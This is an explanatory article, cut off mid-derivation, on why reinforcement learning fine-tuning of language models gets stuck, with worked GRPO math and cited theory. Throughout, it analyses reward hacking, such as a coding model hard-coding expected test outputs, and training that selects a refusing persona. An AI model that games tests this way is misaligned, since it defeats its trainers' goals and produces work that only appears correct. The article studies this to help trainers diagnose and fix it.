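# Local optima and exploration in the reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

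## What reinforcement learning fine-tuning does, and four ways a policy can be stuck

In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a numerical score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely to recur. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing (pretraining) and usually also to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). In this later stage, called reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the model learns from the scores its own answers receive. The scores can come from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as running tests on code the model has written.

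Training of this kind sometimes settles on a strategy that scores fairly well, although a better one exists. Researchers often say such a model is stuck in a local optimum and recommend more exploration, which means sampling answers that the model does not already favour so that the training system can score them. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that exploration helps training escape local optima and discover high-reward behaviour. Whether this works depends on why training has settled and which strategy actually scores higher. At least four different conditions are called "stuck", and exploration cannot fix all of them.

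### One training step

The model is called a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. The *starting policy* is the model when reinforcement learning begins. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the situation. But if the score arrives only at the end, no token before the last receives a reward. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues for treating the whole answer as a single action, which also makes the training step easier to follow.

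The training system draws a batch of prompts and samples several complete answers to each one from the current policy. Each answer is a *rollout*; for a model that uses tools, the rollout is the whole sequence of actions. A scoring program gives every rollout a number, the *measured reward*. The system then computes each rollout's *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than the average for the same prompt. It changes the model's parameters slightly to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable, then repeats the process with new rollouts from the changed policy.

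Proximal policy optimization, an older standard method, estimates the expected score with a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself. Group-relative methods drop that network and compare the rollouts for one prompt with each other. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, with 64 sampled answers per question. It computes

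advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, compares each rollout with the average of the *other* rollouts in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. According to the research group Geodesic, which published a toy model of these dynamics in 2026, GRPO is equivalent to RLOO if it makes one update per batch and skips the division, except for a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb.

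### A coding task with three strategies

Suppose a model must write a function, and an automatic test suite scores the result. The model can fail outright, which earns a reward of 0. It can take a *shortcut*, a strategy that earns measured reward without doing the task as intended. Here, the shortcut is to hard-code the outputs that some of the tests expect, which earns 0.6. The model can also write a function that works in general, which is the *intended solution* and earns 1.0. The starting policy fails with probability 0.099, takes the shortcut with probability 0.9, and writes the intended solution with probability 0.001.

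The average reward at the start is 0.541, so the advantages (before any division) are −0.541 for failure, +0.059 for the shortcut and +0.459 for the intended solution. These values use the average over the whole policy, which a real training step has to estimate from a sample. In a group of eight rollouts with seven shortcuts and one failure, the average reward is 0.525. GRPO assigns each shortcut an advantage of about +0.38 and the failure about −2.65, while RLOO assigns +0.09 and −0.6. Training strengthens the mediocre shortcut in either case, because both methods compare rollouts with others in the group rather than with the best possible answer.

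If one of the seven shortcuts had instead been an intended solution, it would have received a GRPO advantage of about +1.7 and the other six shortcuts only +0.10 each, so a single lucky rollout changes the direction of the step considerably.

At these starting probabilities, all eight rollouts take the shortcut in about 43% of groups. Every rollout's reward then equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's limitations and notes that it arises when tasks are very easy or very hard, and when the policy's answers have become too alike. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often this happens, and therefore to how much a policy can learn from its own attempts. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared two versions of a model before reinforcement learning, one fine-tuned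 on solutions that took varied routes and the other on solutions that took similar routes. The first produced a mix of right and wrong answers on 54.7% of prompts and the second on 46.9%, even though the first was slightly less accurate on average.

### A policy that produces its own training data

In supervised fine-tuning, a trainer can train the model on any answer. Reinforcement learning can directly reinforce a strategy only if the policy samples it, however high the strategy would score. The starting policy's *coverage*, the probability it gives to good solutions, therefore matters a great deal. In the coding example, coverage is 0.001.

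*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose among tools, gives an example of coverage near zero. The researchers applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model, on tasks that required several rounds of tool calls. The reward soon fell towards zero and stayed there because the policy did not find successful sequences to reinforce. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of the format and typical course of an interaction before applying GRPO, the reward climbed steadily to near its maximum.

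*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that reinforcement learning might raise a 10% success rate on mathematics problems to 80% but will make no progress from 0%. This is too strict for a single prompt, because success on related prompts can carry over. The rule holds when the model never succeeds on any prompt in the training set, at least if the score gives no partial credit.

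A behaviour that is sampled occasionally can still grow slowly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour gains weight under GRPO in proportion to the share of rollouts that contain it multiplied by its average advantage. In the coding example, that product is more than a hundred times larger for the shortcut than for the intended solution.

*Entropy* measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) explains that entropy approaches zero as one token's probability approaches 1, which weakens exploration. *Entropy collapse* is a fast fall in entropy during training, after which the rollouts are nearly alike. A policy can have high entropy without exploring any new strategy, for example by wording the same shortcut in fifty different ways, so entropy is an imperfect proxy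 for exploration, though many researchers use it as one. Pretrained models also start with fairly low entropy because, as Ahmadian and colleagues point out, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have already concentrated most of the probability on a few tokens at each step.

The *KL penalty* is a cost for moving away from a reference policy, usually the starting policy. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Training then maximises

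average measured reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Its main purpose is to keep the model's text sound; without it, Ahmadian and colleagues warn, optimising against a learned reward model degrades the text's coherence.

The penalty also changes which policy counts as best. The maximum of the penalised objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by the exponential of reward ÷ β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the coding example with β = 0.04, the best policy writes the intended solution about 96% of the time. With β = 0.1 it takes the shortcut about 94% of the time, because the intended solution was so rare at the start that making it common costs more than the extra reward is worth. The tipping point lies near 0.06. (*DeepSeekMath* also used a coefficient of 0.04, but with rewards rescaled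 by the group's standard deviation, so the figures are not directly comparable.)

### Measured reward and what the trainers want

The measured reward in the example has ranked the three strategies correctly so far, but this isn't guaranteed. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the trainers' true objective and the reward used in training as two separate functions, and trace a wide range of failures to the gap between them. Automatic checks narrow that gap but don't close it. A test suite covers only some inputs, and a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a correct guess with invented working. *Reward hacking* is training that raises measured reward through a shortcut.

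In a slightly different version of the coding example, the ranking is wrong. The shortcut passes every test, for a reward of 1.0, while honest attempts at the intended solution average 0.8 because the model cannot yet solve every task. Geodesic used the same two values in its toy model to represent a hack that always works and a model that can complete 80% of its tasks faithfully. This can happen without a foolish reward, since each correct solution still earns full marks. The shortcut earns more on average only because it is more reliable than the model's honest attempts.

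*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm, which correspond to the two versions of the example. If a bad answer earns more than the best one, maximising the reward can lead to reward hacking. If a bad answer earns more than the current average but less than the best answer, it may only slow training down, because the policy shifts towards it for a while. Midway through training, the two cases could look identical, with the policy taking the shortcut nearly every time and the reward curve flat.

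### True local optimum

In the strict sense, a *local optimum* is a policy that no small change improves, although a distant policy earns more reward. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give a small example, stated in costs instead of rewards. An agent stands in one of two places, left or right. Staying on the left costs 1 per period, staying on the right costs nothing, and moving in either direction costs 2. The policy's only adjustable number is the probability of choosing "right", which must be the same in both places.

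If the agent values the future enough, always choosing right is best. But when an agent that almost always chooses left happens to choose right, it crosses at a cost of 2, and its next choice is almost certainly left, which costs another 2. Staying put would have been better. For this agent, a small increase in the probability of going right therefore raises the total cost, so a method that makes small improvements moves to "always left" and stays there. With the settings that DeWeese and Qu (2026) chose for the same example in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, the cost peaks when the probability of going right is about 0.32. The method ends at "always left" if it starts below that probability and at "always right" if it starts above it.

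According to DeWeese and Qu, the cause is the need for several changed actions in a row. If each new action has a tiny probability p, two of them occur together with probability around p², which is negligible compared with p. The gradient, the direction of fastest improvement, therefore reflects only trajectories with a single changed action, and those score poorly. A similar coding task would be a repair that spans three files, where changing any one file alone breaks the build.

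It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The trap in the two-place example depends on the shared number. Bhandari and Russo prove that it disappears in any finite problem where the policy can choose freely in every situation, provided that training starts cover all the situations that matter. Language models condition on everything they have written so far, which helps them meet the first condition, but they share parameters across all situations and always start from the prompt. The three-strategy example, with one free parameter per strategy, has no true local optimum. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for policies of this form, exact gradients eventually move all probability to the highest-scoring strategies. But Shang and colleagues show that when strategies share parameters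 so that strengthening one weakens the other, a mediocre answer may keep the policy from ever reaching the best one.

### Plateau

A *plateau* is a region where improvement is possible but so slow that training usually ends first. The original coding example leads to one. Once the policy takes the shortcut almost every time, nearly all rollouts earn 0.6, so the advantages shrink towards zero, and so do the updates. Some small change would still raise the average reward, so the policy is not at a local optimum. Shang and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, escaping the plateau can take arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

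The difference between a plateau and a true local optimum matters for the choice of remedy, though it may seem academic to a practitioner with a fixed budget. On a plateau, anything that makes the policy sample the intended solution more often will speed up its escape, because training then reinforces the rewarded samples. At a true local optimum, a few extra samples of one changed action can make the policy worse, so the policy has to try the whole new sequence of actions together.

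### Lock-in by chance sampling

*Lock-in* is the process by which a strategy that the policy samples more often receives more reinforcement, until it crowds out the others. Geodesic simulated it with two strategies that earn the same reward, a third that earns less, and a starting policy that favours neither of the two good ones. Twenty runs from this starting point ended with quite different policies. Whichever good strategy appeared more often by chance in the first few groups gained probability, so it appeared even more often in later groups. Larger groups and a lower learning rate made the final policies vary less, because the sampled updates then came closer to the exact gradient.

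Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if one of two equally rewarded strategies begins with even a slight lead, the ratio between them grows throughout training, even with exact gradients, which involve no chance. When gradients are estimated from samples, chance can also create or reverse that lead.

In the coding example, the intended solution scores higher than the shortcut, so lock-in works slightly differently. One run samples the intended solution early, while a few attempts still don't use the shortcut, and builds on it. Another doesn't sample it before the shortcut takes over, and ends up on a plateau. Lock-in describes how the run got there and the plateau describes what keeps it there, which is one reason people often conflate the two.

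### The best point of a wrong reward

In the variant where the shortcut earns 1.0 and honest attempts average 0.8, a policy that always takes the shortcut is stuck from the trainers' point of view. But it is already at a global optimum of the measured reward, so the optimiser cannot improve on it.

More exploration cannot help here. With the starting probabilities of the coding example, the average reward is about 0.90. An honest attempt averages 0.8, so its average advantage is about −0.10, and sampling more honest attempts only adds to the evidence against them. Starting with a well-behaved policy is not safe either. If the policy makes honest attempts 99% of the time and takes the shortcut 1% of the time, the average reward is 0.802, and the shortcut's advantage is about +0.2. Exploration is how such a policy would find the shortcut. In Geodesic's simulations, policies that began with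 the hack sufficiently suppressed first learned the faithful solution, then moved towards the hack as training continued.

Exploration moves a policy towards whatever earns more measured reward, so it frees the policy from a shortcut only when the intended solution scores higher. Wider search may also make the model better at the task and so raise the intended solution's score from 0.8, but at most to a tie with the shortcut at 1.0. A tie would remove the pressure towards the shortcut but create none towards the intended solution, so a dependable fix has to change the scoring.

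A strong KL penalty can cause a similar problem even when the reward is good. In the original example with β = 0.1, the policy that mostly takes the shortcut maximises the penalised objective. Lowering β would move the policy away from the shortcut, but more sampling would not.

### Telling the conditions apart

You can tell most cases apart by scoring the intended solution directly, training for longer, and repeating the run with different random seeds (the numbers that determine which answers the system samples).

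| Condition | Does the intended solution score higher when tried? | Does longer training help? | Do other seeds end elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True local optimum | Yes | No | Seldom; other starting policies may |
| Plateau | Yes | Yes in principle, perhaps beyond any budget | Mostly in when they leave |
| Lock-in by chance sampling | Higher or equal | Slowly if higher, not if equal | Yes |
| Best point of a wrong reward | No, on average | No, it entrenches the shortcut | Seldom, given enough training |

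The first check takes the least compute because it needs no further training, but it is easy to get wrong. It should use the average reward over the *model's own* honest attempts, which the trainer can obtain by instructing the model to avoid the shortcut and scoring its outputs. A perfect score on a solution the trainer wrote does not show that the reward is sound, because that solution would earn 1.0 in both versions of the coding example. If training uses a KL penalty, the comparison has to include it.

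Longer training takes more compute. It can show that a run was on a plateau, if the run eventually improves, but it cannot rule a plateau out, because a run that has not improved after twice the steps might improve after ten times as many. Training with several seeds is informative mainly when the runs end differently. Ten runs that all end on the shortcut are consistent with every row of the table, including lock-in if the starting policy already leans heavily one way.

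Practitioners also watch for training reward rising while performance falls elsewhere. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports this pattern in agents that work through a computer's command line, and calls it consistent with reward hacking. The same pattern can also appear when the reward is accurate. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to answer in one of two personas, each of which answered multiple-choice questions under one label and refused them under the other. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions with the first label only, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under that label and fell from 0.40 to zero under the other, although the underlying questions were identical. The reward had no loophole on the training questions, but training had selected the persona that did best on them, which refused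 questions under the other label.

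## Theory with exact gradients: why the better strategy can gain ground very slowly

The plateau in the coding example appears even without sampling noise, when the gradient is computed exactly from every strategy's probability and reward instead of estimated from rollouts. This is equivalent to using an infinitely large group of rollouts at every step. Real training never has exact gradients, but assuming them lets us calculate how slow the escape from the plateau is before accounting for sampling noise.

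### The push on each strategy

Give each strategy *a* one adjustable number θ(a), called its *logit*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) ÷ (sum of exp(θ(b)) over all strategies b).

The average reward J is the sum of π(b)r(b) over all strategies, where r(b) is the reward of strategy b. Raising θ(a) slightly changes π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and every other π(b) at the rate −π(a)π(b). Multiplying each of these rates by the matching reward and adding them up gives the gradient of J, which simplifies to

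push on θ(a) = π(a) × (r(a) − J).

The second factor is the advantage. The first is the probability that the policy uses the strategy at all, and it causes most of the trouble. At the start of the coding example, where J = 0.541, the formula gives these values:

| Strategy | Probability | Advantage | Push on its logit | Rate of change of its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.099 | −0.541 | −0.0536 | −0.0095 |
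| Shortcut | 0.9 | +0.059 | +0.0531 | +0.0096 |
| Intended solution | 0.001 | +0.459 | +0.000459 | −0.00004 |

The intended solution has by far the largest advantage, but the push on the shortcut's logit is about 116 times as strong. The last column shows that the intended solution's probability falls even though its logit rises. This happens because probabilities depend on the differences between logits, and the shortcut's logit is rising much faster.

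### The escape time without failures

Now suppose that failures have disappeared and only the shortcut and the intended solution remain. Let p be the probability of the intended solution and Δ the gap between the two rewards, here 0.4. The intended solution's advantage is Δ(1 − p) and the shortcut's is −Δp, so the pushes on their logits are +Δp(1 − p) and −Δp(1 − p). The difference between the logits therefore grows at the rate 2Δp(1 − p). A change in that difference moves p by a further factor of p(1 − p), which gives

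dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)².

One unit of time is 1 ÷ (learning rate) training steps. Since p appears squared, a strategy that is ten times rarer gains probability a hundred times more slowly. Starting from a small value p₀, the policy needs about 1 ÷ (2Δp₀) time units to reach a 50% probability of using the intended solution. That is 1,250 units for p₀ = 0.001 and 1.25 million for p₀ = 0.000001.

Half of the wait passes before p has doubled. By then, the average reward in the first case has risen only from 0.6004 to 0.6008, a change too small to notice on a reward curve.

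Supervised fine-tuning on the intended solution would cover the same distance in about 4 time units. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, attribute the difference to where the training data comes from. A policy that generates its own training examples learns from a strategy only as often as it uses that strategy, so its update is multiplied by an extra factor of p that is absent in supervised training.

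### Failures make the wait longer

The estimate of 1,250 time units is too low for the coding example, because the policy still fails almost 10% of the time at the start. These failures pull the average reward below 0.6, and while it stays there, the shortcut scores above average and training keeps strengthening it.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out when this stops. For three strategies with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, the best one has passed its lowest probability by the time that

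π(best) ÷ π(worst) ≥ (r₂ − r₃) ÷ (2(r₁ − r₂)).

In the coding example, the right-hand side is 0.75 and the starting ratio is about 0.01. Under the exact equations for all three strategies, the probability of the intended solution falls from 0.001 to about 0.00005 and starts to rise only after about 15,000 time units. It reaches one half after about 57,000 units, roughly 45 times the estimate that ignored failures.

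Exact gradient ascent still reaches the best policy eventually. The paper shows that after t steps, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1 ÷ (c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best strategy has at any point in training. With K strategies that start out equally likely, the bound becomes 5K² ÷ t, which soon becomes small if K is small. The bound is nearly useless for the coding example, where it guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after some 4 billion steps, although the policy gets there in about 140,000 at the paper's learning rate of 0.4.

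How much the starting point matters is clearest in the paper's own example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Two starting policies both choose the worst action 94% of the time and differ only in how they divide the remaining 6%:

- From (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), which favours the best action over the second-best, training comes close to the best policy within 100 steps.
- From (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), which favours the second-best, training first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

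The formula for the push explains the difference. In the second case, the second-best action has a slightly smaller advantage than the best (0.751 against 0.851), but the policy uses it five times as often, so its push is more than four times as strong. By the time the worst action has nearly vanished, the policy is close to "always second-best", and the best action's reward is only 0.1 higher.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues measured the dependence on the starting point in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. In a problem with one good action and several equally mediocre ones, the escape time grew in proportion to 1 ÷ π(best). They also proved a lower bound of the same form as the estimate above. For any learning rate up to 1, some starting policies need at least C ÷ (Δ × π(best)) steps to escape, where C is a positive constant.

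### Changing the update

Mei and colleagues report that taking bigger steps to speed up progress, either with large learning rates or by normalising the gradient, does not work well even on simple problems of this kind.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is also a normalisation, and it has a strong effect when nearly all rollouts earn the same reward. With one prompt and exact gradients, it changes how fast the policy moves along its path but not the path itself. In the coding example, the probability of the intended solution would still fall to 0.00005, but it would reach one half after about 400 time units instead of 57,000. Actual training can't rely on that speed-up, because at a probability of 0.00005 only about one in 2,500 groups of eight rollouts contains an intended solution.

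*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) also changes the path the policy takes. It weights each term of the gradient by a factor that depends on the advantage multiplied by the action's *surprisal* (the negative logarithm of its probability). This factor preserves most of the weight of rare successes while removing nearly all the weight of rare failures. In the extreme version, the update drops every action with a negative advantage. Failures then no longer raise the shortcut's probability, and any action that beats the shortcut helps the policy to leave it. From the bad starting point (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the modified update moved toward the best policy without the detour.

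The paper describes the new escape time as logarithmic, but the bound is logarithmic only in the ratio between the probabilities of the dominant action and the best one. It also has 1 − π(dominant) in the denominator, so it is still very large if the policy takes the shortcut 99.9999% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the best action holds at least 1/K of the probability outside the dominant one. The coding example fails this condition, since the intended solution has probability 0.001 and would need about 0.033. The method removes the harm from failures, but it does little for a strategy that the policy hardly ever uses.

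### Why delay compounds over several steps

So far we have considered a policy that makes a single choice. When a policy makes a sequence of choices, the better strategy can take much longer to gain ground, because the value of an early choice depends on how well the policy handles the later ones.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a problem to show how slow learning can be. It is a chain of numbered states with at most three actions in each. In a typical state, the policy can stop for a reward of about 0.5. Moving down the chain gives no immediate reward but eventually gives close to 1 if the policy chooses correctly from then on, so the best policy is to keep moving down. The third action gives about 0.5 and occasionally leads further down the chain. At the bottom, the right action immediately gives close to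 1 and the wrong one close to −1.

Training starts from favourable conditions, with every action equally likely and episodes that can begin in any state. The policy learns the bottom states first. Even this takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the problem, because the construction contains many copies of those states and training visits each copy rarely. Meanwhile, moving on from a higher state leads to states where the policy still acts badly. Stopping for 0.5 is therefore the better choice for the current policy, so training makes moving on less likely.

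The longer the policy waits, the longer it takes to recover. Suppose the state two places further down takes T steps to learn. By then, the probability of moving on from the higher state has fallen to the order of 1/T, and it falls further to the order of 1/T^1.5 before moving on becomes the favoured action. Recovery time is inversely proportional to that probability, so the higher state needs about T^1.5 steps. This repeats every two states, so, ignoring constants, a first delay of 10,000 steps grows to a million, then a billion, then about 30 trillion.

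The resulting lower bound on the number of training steps is

(c₁ ÷ η) × S^(2^(c₂ ÷ (1 − γ))),

where η is the learning rate, S the number of states, c₁ and c₂ positive constants, and γ the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. The quantity 1 ÷ (1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and it appears in an exponent of an exponent. Before that many steps, the average shortfall stays above 0.07 on a scale where the best policy earns close to 1.

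This is a carefully tuned worst case, so it does not predict how long training takes on an ordinary task. But the conditions behind it are common. A coding agent faces a similar choice when it can either patch a symptom now or begin a redesign that pays off only if it also gets the later stages right. While the agent is still bad at those stages, training will teach it to patch.

Li and colleagues contrast their result with *natural policy gradient*, a method that rescales the update according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. The known bounds on its convergence time do not grow with the number of states. For a single prompt, the rescaling removes the factor π(a) from the push, and after time t each strategy's probability is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(r(a)t), where π₀ is the starting policy. The intended solution in the coding example would overtake the shortcut after ln(900)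 ÷ 0.4, or about 17 time units. Proximal policy optimization is related to this method, which may partly explain why it works better in practice than the plain gradient.

### When strategies share parameters

In all the models above, each strategy in each situation has its own logit, so the trap is a plateau rather than a true local optimum. This is not guaranteed in a neural network, where strategies share parameters.

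*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the guarantee fails. It has four actions with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, whose logits depend on two parameters, w₁ and w₂. In one version the logits are −2w₂, w₂, −w₁ and 2w₁, in order of reward. The best two actions depend on the same parameter with opposite signs, so raising the second-best action's logit lowers the best action's. From the starting point tested in the paper, softmax gradient ascent ends at the action worth 8. This is a true local optimum, because every route from there to the best action first lowers the average reward.

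If the second and third actions swap formulas, training from the same starting point reaches 9. The paper proves that softmax gradient ascent always succeeds if some setting of the parameters ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards and the features meet a second condition. In the failing version, no setting gives the right order. Ranking the best action above the second requires a negative w₂, which makes the second action's logit negative. The third action's logit must be lower still, which requires a positive w₁, and that puts the worst action above the second. The failing and succeeding versions approximate the rewards with almost the same error, so approximation error matters much less than ordering.

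Nobody can check this condition for a large language model because it has far too many possible answers to rank. A network with billions of parameters could represent the right order more easily than one with two, which is some reason for optimism. But the theorem applies only to logits that are linear in the parameters, unlike those of a language model.

Sharing can also lengthen a plateau without creating a local optimum. Schaul and colleagues analyse a policy that has to learn the right action in two situations. Each situation has its own parameter, and a third parameter, shared by both, favours one situation's correct action at the expense of the other's. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, then

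dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂).

The first term is the escape equation from before, with a reward gap of 1. The second comes from the shared parameter. When J₁ is small, the first term scales with J₁² and the second with J₁, so the second dominates. At J₁ = 0.001 and J₂ = 0.5, the second term is about 125 times larger, and the policy gets worse in the first situation while it learns the second. It starts to improve in the first, slowly, only after it has mastered the second. In simulations with eight situations, the policy went through several such plateaus, each far longer than the one before.

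The second term is negative because the two situations compete for the shared parameter. If the right behaviour in one situation also helped in the other, the term would be positive, and it would make a rare strategy more common much faster than that strategy's own rewards could. Whether a language model escapes a shortcut on hard prompts may therefore depend largely on what it is learning on easier ones. If the intended solution is rewarded on easy prompts and the learning carries over, the model will also use that solution more on hard prompts, an effect the single-prompt theory leaves out. A shortcut rewarded on easy prompts would spread in the same way.

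Shared parameters also weaken the case for ignoring failures. Mei and Osband give an example in which one parameter sets the probability of the same action in two equally likely situations. The action earns 10 in one and −100 in the other, so the best policy never takes it. Training with the ordinary gradient reaches that policy. Dropping negative advantages discards most of the evidence about the −100, and training settles on a policy that takes the action one time in eleven.

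The same paper tests a small neural network on recognising handwritten digits. The network was first trained to give one particular wrong answer to every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then given 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. With the ordinary gradient, longer training on the wrong answer led to a higher final error, but with the modified update the final error hardly changed. The dependence on the starting point therefore also appears in at least one network with shared parameters, and the modified update helped there despite the counterexample.

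### A KL penalty moves the target

Everything so far concerns how fast a policy approaches the best one. A KL penalty also changes which policy is best, as the coding example showed.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the new optimum step by step. For one prompt, the penalised objective is

Σ π(a)r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a) ÷ π₀(a)),

and the probabilities must sum to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one strategy to another cannot improve the objective, so its derivative must be the same for every strategy. This means that r(a) − β ln(π(a) ÷ π₀(a)) equals one constant for all of them. Solving for π(a) gives

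π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a) ÷ β).

In the coding example, the ratio of the intended solution to the shortcut at the optimum is (0.001 ÷ 0.9) × exp(0.4 ÷ β). It exceeds 1 only if β is below 0.4 ÷ ln(900), or about 0.059, which is the tipping point mentioned earlier. In general, the better strategy comes out ahead only if

β < Δ ÷ ln(π₀(shortcut) ÷ π₀(intended)).

Because this threshold depends on the logarithm of the intended solution's starting probability, it falls fairly slowly as the solution becomes rarer. If the solution starts at 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the threshold only halves, to about 0.029, while the escape time without failures grows a thousandfold. A trainer can therefore easily make a very rare solution optimal by lowering β and still never see it, because the push towards it remains proportional to its probability.

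In this simple setting, a KL penalty works like a limit on training time. The optimum with a penalty of β is the same policy that natural policy gradient reaches without a penalty after a time of 1 ÷ β. For example, a penalty of 0.059 leads to the same policy as stopping after 17 time units, and in that policy the two strategies are tied.

Papers draw different conclusions about whether the penalty keeps a policy's answers varied. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised objective has a single maximum, which gives every action a non-zero probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that common settings, such as a weak penalty combined with equal rewards for all correct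 answers, tend to specify an optimum concentrated on one kind of answer. The two results are compatible because a non-zero probability can be extremely small. In the coding example with β = 0.04, the optimal policy fails about once in a billion attempts. A strategy that rare will almost certainly not appear in any rollout, so the second conclusion is more useful to someone who wants the policy to keep exploring.

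An *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference policy that gives every action the same probability. Its optimum is proportional to exp(r(a) ÷ τ), where τ is the strength of the bonus. This optimum does not depend on the starting policy, so the intended solution, with its higher reward, is more probable than the shortcut at any strength. Mei and colleagues also prove that the bonus speeds up convergence. The error shrinks exponentially instead of as 1/t, although the rate still depends on the starting point. They caution that the exploration it encourages does not target actions whose rewards are uncertain. In language models, trainers usually apply the bonus to tokens and not to strategies. A shortcut that the model can word in many ways then receives a larger bonus than an intended solution with few variants,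 and the shortcut may be more probable at the optimum.

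## Theory with sampled answers: how chance settles a run, and when one discovery is enough

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts. A strategy of probability 0.001 would receive a weak push at every step under exact gradients, but with sampled rollouts it usually receives none and occasionally a strong one. Two runs from the same starting policy can therefore end with different policies.

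### The chance of a discovery

If a strategy has probability p, then n independent rollouts include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The intended solution in the coding example starts at p = 0.001, which gives:

| Rollouts | Chance of at least one intended solution |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 23% |
| 1,024 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

An ordinary strategy can be this rare. Suppose the intended solution requires the model to read the specification first, rewrite a shared helper function and handle empty inputs. If the model makes each of these choices in a tenth of its rollouts, independently of the others, it makes all three in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of them. A given choice has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 16 rollouts, but if the score rewards only the full combination, a choice made without the other two isn't reinforced. Training on other prompts can still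 help. If it doubles the probability of each choice, the combination becomes eight times as likely, and the chance of seeing it in 16 rollouts rises to 12%.

A single prompt may not get many rollouts in a whole run. Barzdukas and colleagues, whose two-persona experiment appeared earlier, used 480 training prompts, batches of 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, and at most 500 steps. A full-length run visits each prompt about 33 times and draws about 270 rollouts for it, so a strategy with probability 0.001 has a 23% chance of appearing on that prompt. The run draws 128,000 rollouts in total, so a shortcut that works on every prompt, such as a trick that makes any test suite pass, would appear about 128 times at the same probability. An intended solution also has this advantage if it is a general habit, but not if it needs a different insight for each task.

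### Groups without a discovery

A group in which all 16 rollouts take the shortcut contributes nothing to the update. GRPO's formula becomes 0 ÷ 0 in this case, as *Predictable GRPO* (2026) points out, and implementations typically add a small constant to the denominator so that the result is zero. The paper reports training three small models on school mathematics problems, with groups of 4 and 16 rollouts. The share of prompts whose rollouts all received the same reward grew during training, most visibly for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat.

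A group that mixes shortcuts and failures does more damage. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so in the softmax model the shortcut's logit rises by as much as the failure's logit falls, while the intended solution's logit doesn't change. When the probability of failure relative to the shortcut has fallen by a factor of 100, the probability of the intended solution relative to the shortcut has fallen by a factor of √100 = 10, even though the policy has never sampled the intended solution. This holds for any group size and any learning rate.

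Suppose training on the coding example uses 300 groups of 16 rollouts and a learning rate of 1. If the intended solution kept its starting probability, 99% of runs would sample it at least once. Because its probability falls during training, only about half would. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability falls more slowly and about five in six runs sample the solution, but each discovery changes the policy much less.

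### How strongly GRPO reinforces a single discovery

Take a group of G rollouts in which G − 1 shortcuts earn the same reward and one discovery earns Δ more. The group average lies Δ ÷ G above the shortcut's reward, so the discovery exceeds the average by Δ(G − 1) ÷ G. The standard deviation is Δ√(G − 1) ÷ G. Dividing one by the other gives

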